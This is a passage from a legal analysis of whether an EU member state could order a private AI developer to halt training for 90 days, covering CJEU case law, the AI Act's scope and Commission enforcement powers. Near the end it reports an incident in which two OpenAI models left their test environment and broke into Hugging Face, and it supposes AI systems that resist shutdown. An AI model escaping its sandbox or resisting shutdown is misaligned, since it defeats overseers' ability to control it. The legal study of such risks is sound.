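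The weakness of this position is that the general principles of EU law, like the Charter, bind a state only within the scope of EU law. The Lithuanian measure fell within that scope because the state was running the tender under EU procurement rules. An AI developer that was not bidding for a public contract would have to rely on the freedom to provide services. That ought to be enough, but Biondi did not have to consider it.

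The Lithuanian companies also lost less than a halted developer would. The state declined to buy from them, but they could still sell cars and railway equipment to other buyers. A government usually has more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to forbid a private company from trading, so if it owes an excluded bidder these guarantees, it should owe a halted developer at least the same ones.

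### Oil and gravel

The Court ruled on the Treaty freedoms themselves in two older cases about security of supply, one involving oil and the other gravel. In *Campus Oil* (72/83), decided in 1984, Ireland was trying to keep its only oil refinery, at Whitegate in County Cork. The state had bought the refinery after the oil companies that owned it wanted to close it. To guarantee that the refinery could sell its output, the government ordered importers to buy up to 35% of their petroleum products from it, at prices fixed by a minister. Campus Oil and several other fuel traders objected that they could buy more cheaply abroad.

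The order restricted imports, so Ireland relied on the public security exception now in Article 36 TFEU. The Court accepted this argument because an interruption of petroleum supplies could threaten public security. A modern state's economy, institutions and essential services depend on petroleum, as does the survival of its inhabitants. As Just Security points out, the judgment extended public security beyond law and order to the needs of society more generally.

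The Court allowed Ireland to make importers buy from the refinery only if no less restrictive measure would achieve the aim, and only in the quantities needed to secure a minimum supply in a crisis and keep the refinery working. The order could also serve Ireland's economic interests, as long as security justified it. Existing Community rules on oil shortages did not prevent the order, because they could not guarantee that Ireland would get the fuel it needed.

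*Campus Oil* is a useful precedent for a government that fears an AI model could disable hospitals or the power supply, since it would be protecting the same institutions and services as Ireland was. The case also suggests that a state can act before a crisis begins, because Ireland was preparing for a shortage that might never come. But the fuel traders stayed in business and bought about two-thirds of their supplies wherever they liked. A complete stop, even for 90 days, is a harsher measure, and the government would have to explain why a milder one would not be enough.

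*Xella Magyarország* (C-106/22), decided in July 2023, showed the limits of the argument. Xella, which makes building materials in Hungary, wanted to buy a company with a quarry that produced gravel, sand and clay. It was already buying about 90% of the quarry's output. Xella belonged to a German company, which was indirectly owned by a company registered in Bermuda. In 2021 a Hungarian minister prohibited the purchase under a law on foreign investment. He argued that the building industry needed a secure supply of raw materials and that indirect ownership from Bermuda put that supply at risk.

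The Court ruled against Hungary in *Xella*. It held that the ban restricted the freedom of establishment, and that the public security exception requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Oil, telecoms and energy supplies could meet that standard, but the local supply of gravel to builders could not. The quarry also accounted for only about half a percent of national production. Ćapeta wrote the Opinion in this case too, and also advised against Hungary.

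Hungary could not rely on the EU's regulation on screening foreign investment, because the Court held that it did not cover a purchase by a company established in the EU. The Court decided the case under the Treaty freedom instead. This precedent is helpful for an AI developer, because a minister had issued an order against one private transaction, citing security, and the Court needed no directive or regulation to review it. Its value is limited because the security claim was not a serious one. Judges can easily reject a claim about gravel, so *Xella* shows little about how far they would trust a government that was worried about something dangerous.

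### Two orders at national level

Most security orders never reach the EU Court of Justice. In June 2026, a Copenhagen court ordered the Danish state to pay the network operator TDC NET about $12 million for having to remove Huawei equipment under Denmark's security restrictions on telecoms operators. Huawei had supplied TDC NET since 2011. Xu (2026) reports in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear* that the court held the removal went beyond regulation and entitled the company to damages.

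It is not clear whether TDC NET argued EU law. The court's reasoning resembles a distinction in Danish constitutional law, under which an owner must accept ordinary regulation but must receive full compensation for expropriation. The award is therefore probably based more on the Danish Constitution than on the Charter. It doesn't contradict Ćapeta, because EU law generally lets a state compensate companies more generously than the Charter requires.

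A Danish ministry had already warned that *Elisa Eesti* could affect the country's telecoms security law and its risk assessments, according to MLex's *Denmark flags EU law fears over Estonian Huawei security dispute*. The TDC NET ruling suggests that an AI developer that fails to overturn an order could still win money under the national constitution, but this would not put the model back online.

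The Dutch government's intervention at Nexperia is the closest an EU country has come to a sudden halt order. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025 the economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law, to bar Nexperia from moving assets, technology or staff without his consent for up to a year. He said that serious failings in the company's management threatened to deprive the Netherlands and Europe of important technology and, in an emergency, of the chips themselves.

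Meanwhile, in a separate case, Nexperia's own executives asked the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, a court that deals with disputes inside companies, to act against the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who was also Wingtech's founder. The judges suspended him and put almost all of Wingtech's shares under an independent administrator. They acted under Dutch company law and did not decide whether the minister's order complied with EU law.

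China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory there, and European carmakers began to run short of chips. On 19 November, after talks with the Chinese authorities, Karremans suspended his order, which had lasted 50 days. No court appears to have reviewed whether the order complied with EU law.

If one had, Wingtech would have been in a weaker position than Xella. Companies from outside the EU do not have the freedom of establishment, which Xella could invoke because of its German parent. The free movement of capital protects investors from outside the EU, but the Court usually examines measures aimed at shareholders who control a company under the rules on establishment. The nationality of an AI developer's owners could matter for the same reason, although a developer established in the EU could still rely on its own freedom to provide services, whoever held its shares.

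The Dutch minister acted within days, against one named company, on information the public could not check. A government that wanted to stop a training run would act in much the same way. But the minister wanted production to continue, and a halt order would have the opposite purpose. He suspended his order because of pressure from China and the car industry, not because of a judge, and did so in less time than the 90 days of the halt order.

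The table compares the six measures with a halt order against a private, civilian developer.

| Measure | Legal basis | Result | Likeness to a halt order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland makes fuel importers buy from its refinery (*Campus Oil*, 1984) | Public security exception to the free movement of goods | Justified in principle, within strict limits | Moderate: protects essential services, but the importers could go on trading |
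| Hungary blocks the purchase of a quarry (*Xella*, 2023) | Public security exception to the freedom of establishment | Not justified | Moderate: an order against one company, but on a weak security claim |
| Estonia limits the use of Huawei equipment (*Elisa Eesti*) | Telecoms Code, with Article 52(1) TFEU and the Charter | Opinion: EU law applies, and a specific risk can justify the limits; judgment pending | High: binds a private civilian company, but with years of notice and a directive that covers the field |
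| Lithuania excludes bidders from tenders (*Autovici* and *Skinest Baltija*) | General principles of EU law and the Charter, outside the procurement directives' rules on exclusion | Opinion: allowed, with guarantees; judgment pending | Low: the state chooses its own suppliers |
| Denmark makes TDC NET remove Huawei equipment | Probably the Danish Constitution, as regards compensation | About $12 million for the company | High in its effect on the company, but of little use on the scope of EU law |
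| The Netherlands controls decisions at Nexperia | Goods Availability Act of 1952 | The minister suspended the order after 50 days; apparently no ruling on EU law | High in form: sudden and aimed at one company, but meant to keep production going |

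## Does the AI Act leave a member state room to stop a developer?

The AI Act probably leaves a member state freer to stop a training run than to ban a finished model. The Act hardly applies to development before release, so a government that stopped a training run would mainly have to justify doing so under the Treaty freedoms. Once a company sells a general-purpose model in the EU, however, only the Commission enforces the Act's rules on that model, and a national ban would be harder to defend.

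The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules have taken effect in stages since then. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. A law firm's comparison of the two versions, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to the national security clause in Article 2(3) or to the research exemptions in Article 2(6) and 2(8). But the Omnibus moved some supervision from national authorities to the Commission.

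The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, and some provisions that matter for a halt order cover only one of the two. A model is the result of a training run, and a system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

### The two parts of Article 2(3)

Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the text in force since 27 July 2026. The first part of Article 2(3) provides that the Act does not "in any event, affect the competences of the Member States" over national security, whatever kind of entity a state has entrusted with the relevant tasks. The second part excludes AI systems from the Act if a public body or a company markets or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

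The second part would not help a government that wanted to halt a civilian model, because it depends on what the system is used for rather than why the state wants to stop it. If a minister banned a chatbot because it endangered the country, neither the minister nor the company's customers would be using the chatbot for national security.

Recital 24, one of the introductory paragraphs explaining the legislators' reasons, supports this reading. The Act covers a system that a company sells for both security and civilian purposes. If an army buys a civilian product, the army's use falls outside the Act, but the company's other sales are still covered. The exclusion also mentions only AI systems, whereas the research exemptions in the same article mention both systems and models. Even if the exclusion covered models, a general-purpose model on sale to the public would not meet the requirement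 that it be "exclusively" for military or security purposes.

The first part is more promising for the government, because it concerns the states' powers rather than the product. The company could object that nobody has entrusted it with anything, and that the clause protects a state that hires a contractor to run surveillance software but not one that gives orders to an unwilling business.

But the words about entities widen the clause. They rule out the argument that a task ceases to be national security once a private firm performs it, and they don't restrict the clause to cases involving a private firm. With a halt order, a minister or a cyber agency performs the security task, and the company only has to obey.

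The company would do better to argue about the word "competences". If states must respect EU law when they use their competence over national security, as the Court has held, the first part gives a government nothing beyond Article 4(2) TEU. In *Elisa Eesti*, Advocate General Ćapeta did not read a comparable clause in the telecoms code as exempting Estonia's permit rule. The Court has also treated the words "shall not affect" in Article 72 TFEU as a derogation that a state must justify.

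Still, the legislators wrote "in any event" into the AI Act after the 2020 judgments, when they knew how the Court treated security claims, so they presumably meant the clause to have some effect. A court could hold that a developer cannot use the AI Act to defeat a genuine national security order, though the developer would keep its Treaty freedoms. This is probably the most that a government could get from the first part. It would still be useful, because the government could rely on the ordinary public security exceptions without first having to answer objections based on the AI Act.

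### Vogiatzoglou's objection

In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that the legislators had no right to draft Article 2(3) as they did. She reads *La Quadrature du Net* as confining the national security exception to what governments do without involving private actors. Article 2(3) does not make that distinction, and its wording closely follows the Council's failed proposal for the ePrivacy Regulation. She regards the Court's case law as part of EU primary law, which ranks above the AI Act, so the Court could one day bring the Act's scope back into line with those rulings.

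In recital 24, the legislators justified the exclusion for national security by the states' sole responsibility under Article 4(2), the operational needs of security work and the existence of specific national rules. For defence, they added that public international law was a more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. But the recital doesn't mention the 2020 judgments, and it will not convince anyone who agrees with the Court's reading of Article 4(2).

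A better reply is that in 2020 the Court held governments to an existing EU rule, but did not require the EU to have a rule for every use of AI by a private security contractor. The AI Act's exclusion applies regardless of who acts, as did the one in the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the Court respected in the airline passenger case. Vogiatzoglou therefore seems to overstate the conflict, at least for the second part of Article 2(3).

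She is more convincing about how little the exclusion may achieve. If a security agency's system uses personal data that private companies collected, EU data protection law and the Charter can still apply. A developer that sells the same system to an intelligence service and to the police must comply with the AI Act, because police work is not national security. It could build two versions instead, but that may not be profitable. When a product first goes on sale, it may also be impossible to tell whether its uses will count as national or public security.

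The dispute has limited bearing on a halt order. Vogiatzoglou worries about authorities that use AI without the Act's safeguards, whereas the government in the 90-day case wants to stop a company from using it. The Act would cover a civilian model even if the Court narrowed the second part. Her argument matters more for the first part, because a halt order imposes a duty on a private business, and the Court kept that kind of measure within EU law in 2020.

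### Has the Act replaced national powers to halt AI?

If the AI Act harmonises exhaustively, the government cannot rely on the Treaty's general exceptions. Recital 1 suggests that it does. According to that recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to do so. No article authorises a minister to halt a model for national security reasons, so the company would argue that the minister cannot halt one.

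The Act's articles would also support the company. Article 1 lists improving the internal market among the Act's purposes and includes harmonised rules for putting AI systems and general-purpose models on that market. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 3* records the underlying concern that some states were already considering their own AI rules and that different rules could fragment the market. Article 2(11) expressly lets states adopt rules that better protect workers when employers use AI. That permission would be largely unnecessary if states could freely add stricter rules.

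The Act also covers some of the dangers that a government would cite. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and the definition includes foreseeable harm to public security. The company could argue that the legislators had considered dangerous models and had given the Commission the job of dealing with them.

But the company's strongest textual support is Recital 1, and under the Court's case law a recital has no binding force and cannot override an article. Many EU product laws, such as the Machinery Regulation of 2023 and the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, contain an article that forbids member states from obstructing products that comply with the law. The AI Act has no such article. Recital 1 also refers to AI systems and does not mention models.

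The harmonisation argument is therefore strong against a national law that requires every chatbot provider to have a licence, since such a law would serve the same purpose as the Act by different means. It is weaker against a one-off security order, because the first part of Article 2(3) shows that the legislators did not mean to regulate national security exhaustively. It is weakest against an order that concerns only training.

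### A model that is still in training

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI systems or models before their release. The European Commission's official Q&A, *Scope and objectives*, confirms that development and prototyping before release are not subject to the Act. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it markets them.

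Article 2(6) also exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This would cover a university's experimental model, even once the university was using it. A company that intends to sell its model would normally have to rely on Article 2(8), and would lose that exemption when it released the model.

The Act could hardly have replaced national rules on an activity it does not regulate. Recital 1 mentions restrictions on "development", but it cannot widen the scope that Article 2(8) limits. A government that stopped a training run could therefore rely on the Treaty exceptions. Article 2(8) also requires development to comply with "applicable Union law", so the legislators plainly did not think that training fell outside EU law altogether.

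The Act may leave room for one part of the 90-day halt order but not the other. The instruction to stop training affects only development. The instruction to keep the model offline prevents its release, and the Act harmonises the rules for release. It would be odd if a state could avoid those rules by banning a model the day before its launch instead of the day after. A cautious government might therefore order only the training to stop, but the company could then release the unfinished model. An order that also removed the company's existing models from the market would conflict with the Act much more clearly.

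It may also be unclear whether a company has already released a model. The Act defines placing on the market as first making a model or system available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. A preview for a few selected customers would probably meet this definition. A company can also put an AI system into service by supplying it for its own use, so a developer whose staff use an unreleased model in their daily work might already have lost the exemption for the system they use. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions.

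### The duties for models with systemic risk

The Act's duties for the most powerful models make Article 2(8) less clear than it first appears. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 52, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that threshold or the company learns that it will. Companies plan their computing needs in advance, so the duty can arise before training ends.

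Article 55 then requires the company to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The systemic risks include those from the model's development. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the Commission says companies must address harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights.

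A developer could use these duties to argue that the Act already governs the training of large models. A government would reply that Article 2(8) makes no exception for large models. It could add that the duties fall on a "provider", which the Act defines as somebody who develops a model and places it on the market. Article 2(8) and the duties are consistent if the duties are in effect conditions for placing a model on the market. A company would then have to deal with the risks that arose during training before it released a model, but the duties would not apply if it never released the model, because it would not be a provider.

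The government's side of this argument is only slightly stronger, because the notification duty makes little sense if the Act doesn't apply to a model until its release. But even if the duties begin during training, they require the company to make the model safer and don't give it a right to finish the run. The overlap would matter most if the government feared the same risk that the company had to assess under Article 55, such as loss of control. A judge might then ask why the government had not taken its evidence to the Commission.

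### What the Commission can order

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission acts through its AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists the measures that it may request from a provider where necessary and appropriate:

- complying with the provider's duties under the Act;
- reducing a systemic risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern;
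- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.

Before making a request under Article 93, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a recital showing that the legislators meant these requests to be a way of enforcing the Act. Ignoring one is among the grounds for a fine under Article 101. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and Article 101 applies the higher of the two.

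All the measures in the last category concern a model's availability, and none expressly covers training. Stan also reports that the Commission can evaluate models before their release, which is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), at least for a model that the company has not yet supplied. The Commission could probably warn the company that it would not tolerate the model on the market, and many companies would heed the warning. But the Act gives neither the Commission nor a national authority a clear power to stop a training run.

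A government could use this gap to argue that it had to act because nobody else could. It would still need a national law authorising the order, since a gap in the AI Act gives a minister no powers.

The Commission's exclusive power under Article 88 covers only enforcement of the Act's rules on models. A minister who orders a halt under a national security law is not enforcing those rules, so Article 88 does not by itself forbid the order. The order would be harder to defend if the Commission had evaluated the same model and found the risk acceptable, because the government would then be contradicting the body that the Act put in charge.

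### What national authorities can order

National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, have their own powers over AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the main procedure:

1. An authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and evaluates whether it complies with the Act.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
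3. If the company fails to act, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system on its national market and informs the Commission and the other states.
4. If neither the Commission nor another state's authority objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. The period is 30 days for practices that the Act prohibits outright.

If somebody does object, the Commission decides under Article 81 whether the national measure may stand. Article 80 lets authorities act against a system that its provider has wrongly classified as not high-risk. (High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, or as safety parts in certain products.)

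Article 79 would be a poor basis for a halt order. It applies to AI systems, not models, and the ban it allows covers only the national market. It also requires a breach of the Act, and a model can be dangerous without breaching it. The general EU regulation on market surveillance counts dangers to public security among a product's risks, but Article 79 mentions only health, safety and fundamental rights.

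Article 82 is closer to what a worried government would want, because it covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. According to the European Commission's *Article 82*, the danger may be to "other aspects of public interest protection", which could well include security. The authority can require the company to remove the risk, and the Commission then decides whether the national measure was justified. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose chatbot is not normally one.

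The Omnibus reduced national powers further. The AI Office now has exclusive competence over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain competent for some systems, such as those used as safety components in critical infrastructure. This exception depends on what a system is meant to do, so it would not cover a chatbot merely because somebody could use it to attack a power station.

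A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to investigate. The Office must reply within four months on whether it will use its powers. The 90-day halt order would expire before that deadline, so a government that wants to act quickly has a reason to prefer its own security law.

| What the government is worried about | Who can act under the AI Act | What they can order |
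|---|---|---|
| A model in training that nobody outside the company has received | Nobody has a clear power | No express power to stop training |
| A general-purpose model on the EU market | The Commission | Compliance, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| A developer's own system built on its own model | The AI Office, with some exceptions | Correction, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
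| Most other AI systems | National authorities, with the Commission deciding disputes | Correction, withdrawal or recall, then a provisional national ban |
| A high-risk system that complies but is still dangerous | The national authority or the AI Office, depending on the system | Measures that remove the risk; the Commission reviews national ones |

### Dates and use so far

The definitions and the national security clause have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, when the procedures in Articles 79 to 82 also began to apply. The Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in certain regulated products. Until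 then, Article 82 will have little practical use, and authorities acting under Article 79 can mostly look for prohibited practices or missing transparency notices.

The Commission has started cautiously. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal questions to model providers on 24 August 2026. As of early December, the Office does not appear to have asked any company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

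One incident has raised doubts about whether the EU would notice a danger in time. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

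A government could cite this as a reason not to wait for the Commission, but the evidence is limited because the Commission's enforcement powers had not yet begun when the incident became public. National authorities were hardly better prepared. 高 notes that by March only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, although the deadline had passed in August 2025.

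### Stricter national rules under Article 114 TFEU

If a court held that the AI Act ruled out a national halt, the government could still invoke Article 114 TFEU, the Act's main legal basis. Article 114 lets a state depart from harmonised rules in a few situations, with the Commission's approval.

Article 114(4) lets a state keep a national rule that it already had when the EU harmonised the field, on grounds that include public security. To use this provision against an AI developer, a government would need a suitable law from before the AI Act. It might cite an emergency statute like the Dutch Goods Availability Act of 1952, but the Commission could well answer that a general emergency power is not a rule about AI.

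A state that wants to introduce a new rule must use Article 114(5), which is narrower. The rule must protect the environment or the working environment, so national security is not a valid ground. It must also rest on new scientific evidence and address a problem specific to that state which arose after the harmonisation. These conditions are hard to meet. In 2003 the Commission rejected Upper Austria's planned ban on genetically modified crops because Austria had shown neither new evidence nor a problem specific to the region, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2007. Few dangers from an AI model would be specific to one country, since people can usually use the model from anywhere.

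Under Article 114(6), the Commission has six months to approve or reject the national rule. It must check whether the rule is arbitrary discrimination, disguised protectionism or an obstacle to the internal market. In complex cases without danger to human health, it can extend the period by up to six months. If it does not decide in time, the rule counts as approved. The state may not apply the rule while it waits, so even if the Commission approved it, the approval would come too late for an emergency.

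Two other paragraphs of Article 114 help the state only by prompting new EU rules. Article 114(7) requires the Commission to consider changing the EU legislation when it approves a national exception. Article 114(8) requires the same when a state reports a specific public health problem in a harmonised field. For example, a government could report a model that helps people make biological weapons, but the company could go on training it while the Commission decided whether to act.

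Article 114(9) lets the Commission or another member state go straight to the Court of Justice if a government misuses these powers. Article 114(10) requires harmonising laws to include, where appropriate, a safeguard clause that lets states take provisional measures under EU control. The legislators could have used such a clause to let states provisionally suspend a dangerous general-purpose model for public security reasons, with the Commission reviewing the decision afterwards. They created a similar procedure for AI systems in Articles 79 to 82 of the AI Act, but not for models.

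## Would an order stopping a private, civilian AI developer count as national security?

The 90-day halt order could count as a national security measure, but EU law would probably still apply, so the government could still have to justify the order even if its aim is national security. EU law applies if the order hinders business between member states. Whether the aim is national security, as the Court uses the term, depends on what the government fears and how specific its evidence is.

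### A link to another member state

The halt order resembles the telecoms laws of 2020 because it tells a private company what to do. But no general EU rule forbids governments from giving companies orders. The AI Act hardly covers a model before its release, so a company challenging an order to stop training would have to rely mainly on the Treaty freedoms, which protect only business between member states.

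Fernand Ullens de Schooten, a Belgian, ran a medical laboratory in Belgium. Under Belgian law, only doctors, pharmacists and chemistry graduates could operate a laboratory paid by public health insurance. The Belgian courts convicted him of concealing that his laboratory operated illegally. He later sued Belgium for €35 million, mostly for being unable to run the business, arguing that the rule had breached EU law.

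In *Fernand Ullens de Schooten v État belge* (2016), the CJEU's Grand Chamber held that the freedoms of establishment, services and capital do not apply to a purely internal situation, meaning one confined in all respects within a single member state. The Court had examined Belgium's restrictions on laboratories under the freedom of establishment in 1987, but this did not help Ullens de Schooten because the Commission had brought that case. In cases brought by the Commission, the Court asks whether a rule could deter operators from other member states in general. A preliminary ruling helps a national judge decide one dispute, so that dispute needs its own link to another member state.

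The Court listed four situations in which it may interpret the freedoms even though all the facts are domestic:

- People or companies in other member states might want to do the same business, and the national rule could affect them.
- The national court is deciding whether to annul a rule that also applies to nationals of other member states.
- National law gives the state's own nationals the rights that EU law would give other EU nationals.
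- National law has adopted the EU rule for domestic situations.

In each of them, the national court must explain the link when it sends its questions. A purely domestic AI developer could perhaps use the second to challenge a law that let ministers halt any AI company, but it would be less useful against an order addressed to that developer alone.

The company in the 90-day case has customers across the EU, so it doesn't need any of these. *Purely internal situations and the limits of EU law*, an article about the Belgian judgment, doubts whether the concept of a purely internal situation is useful. Few companies that sell software online have customers in only one country. But a new AI laboratory may have no product or customers. It would then need another cross-border link, such as investors in another member state or computing power that it buys there. Sales to the United States would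 not be enough, because the Treaty protects the freedom to provide services within the Union.

### A company against its own government

The developer's home state will often be the one that can stop a training run. The freedom to provide services also protects a company against its home state if its customers are in another member state.

Alpine Investments, a Dutch company, offered advice and other services for trading commodities futures, which are contracts to buy or sell goods such as grain at a fixed price on a later date. It had clients in the Netherlands, Belgium, France and Britain, but no office abroad. In 1991 the Dutch finance minister received many complaints from investors who had lost money on these futures, some of them in other member states. He banned the company from contacting potential clients unless they had agreed in writing to be contacted. Alpine Investments argued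 that he could not stop it from phoning people abroad.

The CJEU's *Alpine Investments BV v Minister van Financiën* (1995) is useful to an AI developer partly because no EU directive covered the Dutch ban on cold calling, so the Court decided the case on the Treaty alone. The Dutch and British governments argued that the ban was general, did not discriminate and gave Dutch companies no advantage. The Court held that it was still a restriction because it directly affected the company's access to customers in other member states. This applied even though the company had not yet found those customers, since the freedom to provide services would be illusory if states could restrict offers.

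An order to keep an AI model offline is clearly a restriction, since it takes away the service itself, while the ban took away only one way of finding clients. An order to stop training is harder to classify, because a training run is not a service to anybody. The government could argue that the order's effect on later sales is too uncertain. The Court used similar reasoning in *Peralta* (1994), where it found that an Italian ban on discharging chemicals at sea had too uncertain and indirect an effect on trade in those chemicals. The government's argument would be weak if the company had announced a release date, and stronger if the run was an experiment that might never lead to a product.

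Alpine Investments lost the case despite winning on this point. The CJEU accepted that the Netherlands could protect the good reputation of its financial sector, and it considered the ban moderate because it covered only one market and one way of approaching clients. It also thought that the state from which the calls came was best placed to regulate them. A government could similarly argue that the state where a data centre stands is best placed to regulate it. But the Court added that protecting consumers in other member states was not in itself a task for the Dutch authorities. A government that halts a model would therefore do better to cite the danger to its own population than the danger to the world.

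### When the Charter applies

If a Treaty freedom applies to the order, the Charter applies too. The leading case concerned Hans Åkerberg Fransson, who had given the Swedish authorities false information about value added tax. They imposed a tax surcharge and then prosecuted him. He relied on the Charter right not to be punished twice for the same act. Five governments and the Commission objected that Sweden had not been implementing EU law.

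In *Åklagaren v Hans Åkerberg Fransson* (2013), the CJEU held that the Charter applied to a state's penalties for VAT offences, because EU law requires states to collect VAT properly. It held that the Charter applies in every situation that falls within EU law. But the Charter cannot itself bring a situation within EU law, so a developer with no cross-border link could not bring its case within EU law just by citing its freedom to conduct a business.

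That case involved a directive on value added tax, but the company facing the halt order might have only the Treaty to rely on. The CJEU's *Pfleger and Others* (2014) shows that the Charter can still apply. Austria allowed gaming machines only under a small number of licences. Four governments argued that the Charter did not apply because the EU had not harmonised gambling law. The Court held that a state implements EU law whenever it uses an exception to justify obstructing a Treaty freedom. The Charter would therefore bind a government that defended the halt order on public security grounds. In *protectus*, the Charter did not cover access to Slovakia's own secrets. The result was different there because the Slovak court had not asked about a Treaty freedom.

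The Charter might add little to the company's argument about lost business. In *Pfleger* the Court saw no need to examine the freedom to conduct a business and the right to property separately, because its review under the freedom to provide services already covered them. The Charter's guarantees of access to a court will probably matter more.

### The best argument that EU law does not apply

A government could reply that the 2020 cases depended on a directive that mentioned national security, whereas the Treaty articles on services mention only public security. On this view, the member states never agreed that general trade rules should govern their response to a threat to their existence.

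The government could also point out that the Court has been inconsistent about what counts as an activity of the state. As *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* explains, the Court accepted in *Tele2* that laws made under Article 15(1) of the ePrivacy Directive concern activities characteristic of states and unrelated to the fields in which individuals are active, but still held that the directive covered them. Two years later, in *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), it used nearly the same words to describe what the directive excludes, and concluded that duties to retain data or give access to it were not such activities. The article calls this reasoning "rather circular". The government could argue that if the distinction between state and private activities is this unstable even for telecoms data, the Court should not extend it to the rest of the economy.

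In *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, Prabu and Wisniak (2026) want campaigners to use the rulings against governments that deploy AI for surveillance. But they list as an open question whether rulings "rooted in electronic communications" extend to AI systems.

This is a fair criticism of the telecoms cases, but the company could win without them. Under the Treaty freedoms, the Court asks whether a measure hinders business between member states, so it does not first have to decide whether the activity belongs to the state. It did not need a directive in *Alpine Investments* or in *Xella*, the Hungarian quarry case. The government would then have to argue that "public security" in the Treaty does not cover the gravest dangers, but Advocate General Ćapeta assumed in *Elisa Eesti* that it does. The Court would probably hold that EU law applies, although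 it does not appear to have ruled on this point in a case involving a danger as grave as the one the government would allege here.

### Kinds of danger and degrees of evidence

The Court defines national security by the kind of danger involved, but in the data retention cases it also required concrete circumstances showing that the threat was present or foreseeable. A danger can therefore be grave enough to meet the definition even when the evidence for it is insufficient.

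The Court developed that requirement for orders to store everyone's data, so it does not apply directly to a halt order. Under the Treaty freedoms, the government would have to show a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. But if the government invoked national security to give its case extra weight, a court would probably expect evidence of a similar standard to that in the data cases.

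### An imminent attack on infrastructure

Suppose the intelligence services learn that a hostile group has access to the company's model and plans to use it within weeks to shut down the national power grid. That threat would count as a national security matter on almost any reading, because the attack would directly threaten the population, much as terrorism does, and the government would know who was planning it, how and roughly when.

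A smaller attack would be harder to classify. If a criminal gang used the model to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom, people might die, but the Court has refused to treat even particularly serious crime as a threat to national security. A gang that blacked out the whole country for a week might threaten national security even if it only wanted money, because the definition depends on whether an activity could seriously destabilise the country.

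The developer's innocence would not affect whether the order counts as a national security measure. The Court accepted that orders to the telecoms operators could serve national security, even though the operators had done nothing wrong either. The company could argue that stopping its training run would not prevent an attack with an existing model. That is a good argument, but it concerns proportionality, not whether the order's aim is national security.

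### Loss of control

The second possible ground is that the company's AI systems do most of the research that produces their successors, each generation works faster than the last, and the staff can no longer check what the systems are doing. The government would fear that the company will end up with a system that resists shutdown and can do great damage.

The Court's main example of a threat to national security is terrorism, but a case about AI development may involve no hostile person. The Court also spoke of preventing and punishing activities, and although punishment suggests a culprit, prevention does not require one. Training a model is an activity, so the wording covers it if it could seriously destabilise the country, even though nobody intends any harm. If a court disagreed, the government could still rely on public security, which in *Campus Oil* concerned the danger of an interruption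 of the fuel supply, whatever its cause.

A member state would have difficulty providing evidence of the threat. It could not point to a country that had already lost control of an AI in this way, whereas the French government could list six attacks in a single year. The closest precedent might be the break-in at Hugging Face by two OpenAI models. That incident makes the fear less hypothetical, but it would not show that another company's model was likely to do something similar, let alone something much worse.

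### What "foreseeable" can mean when experts disagree

The government would probably call experts, and the company would find others who disagreed with them. For example, the government's expert might predict that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers within two years, while the company's expert might predict that AI will not outperform professionals in every office job for at least twenty years.

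These forecasts would contradict each other less directly than a judge comparing only the dates might think, because they predict different milestones. An AI could replace the best AI researchers long before it outperformed lawyers, accountants and all other desk workers, and the first milestone is the one that matters for self-improvement.

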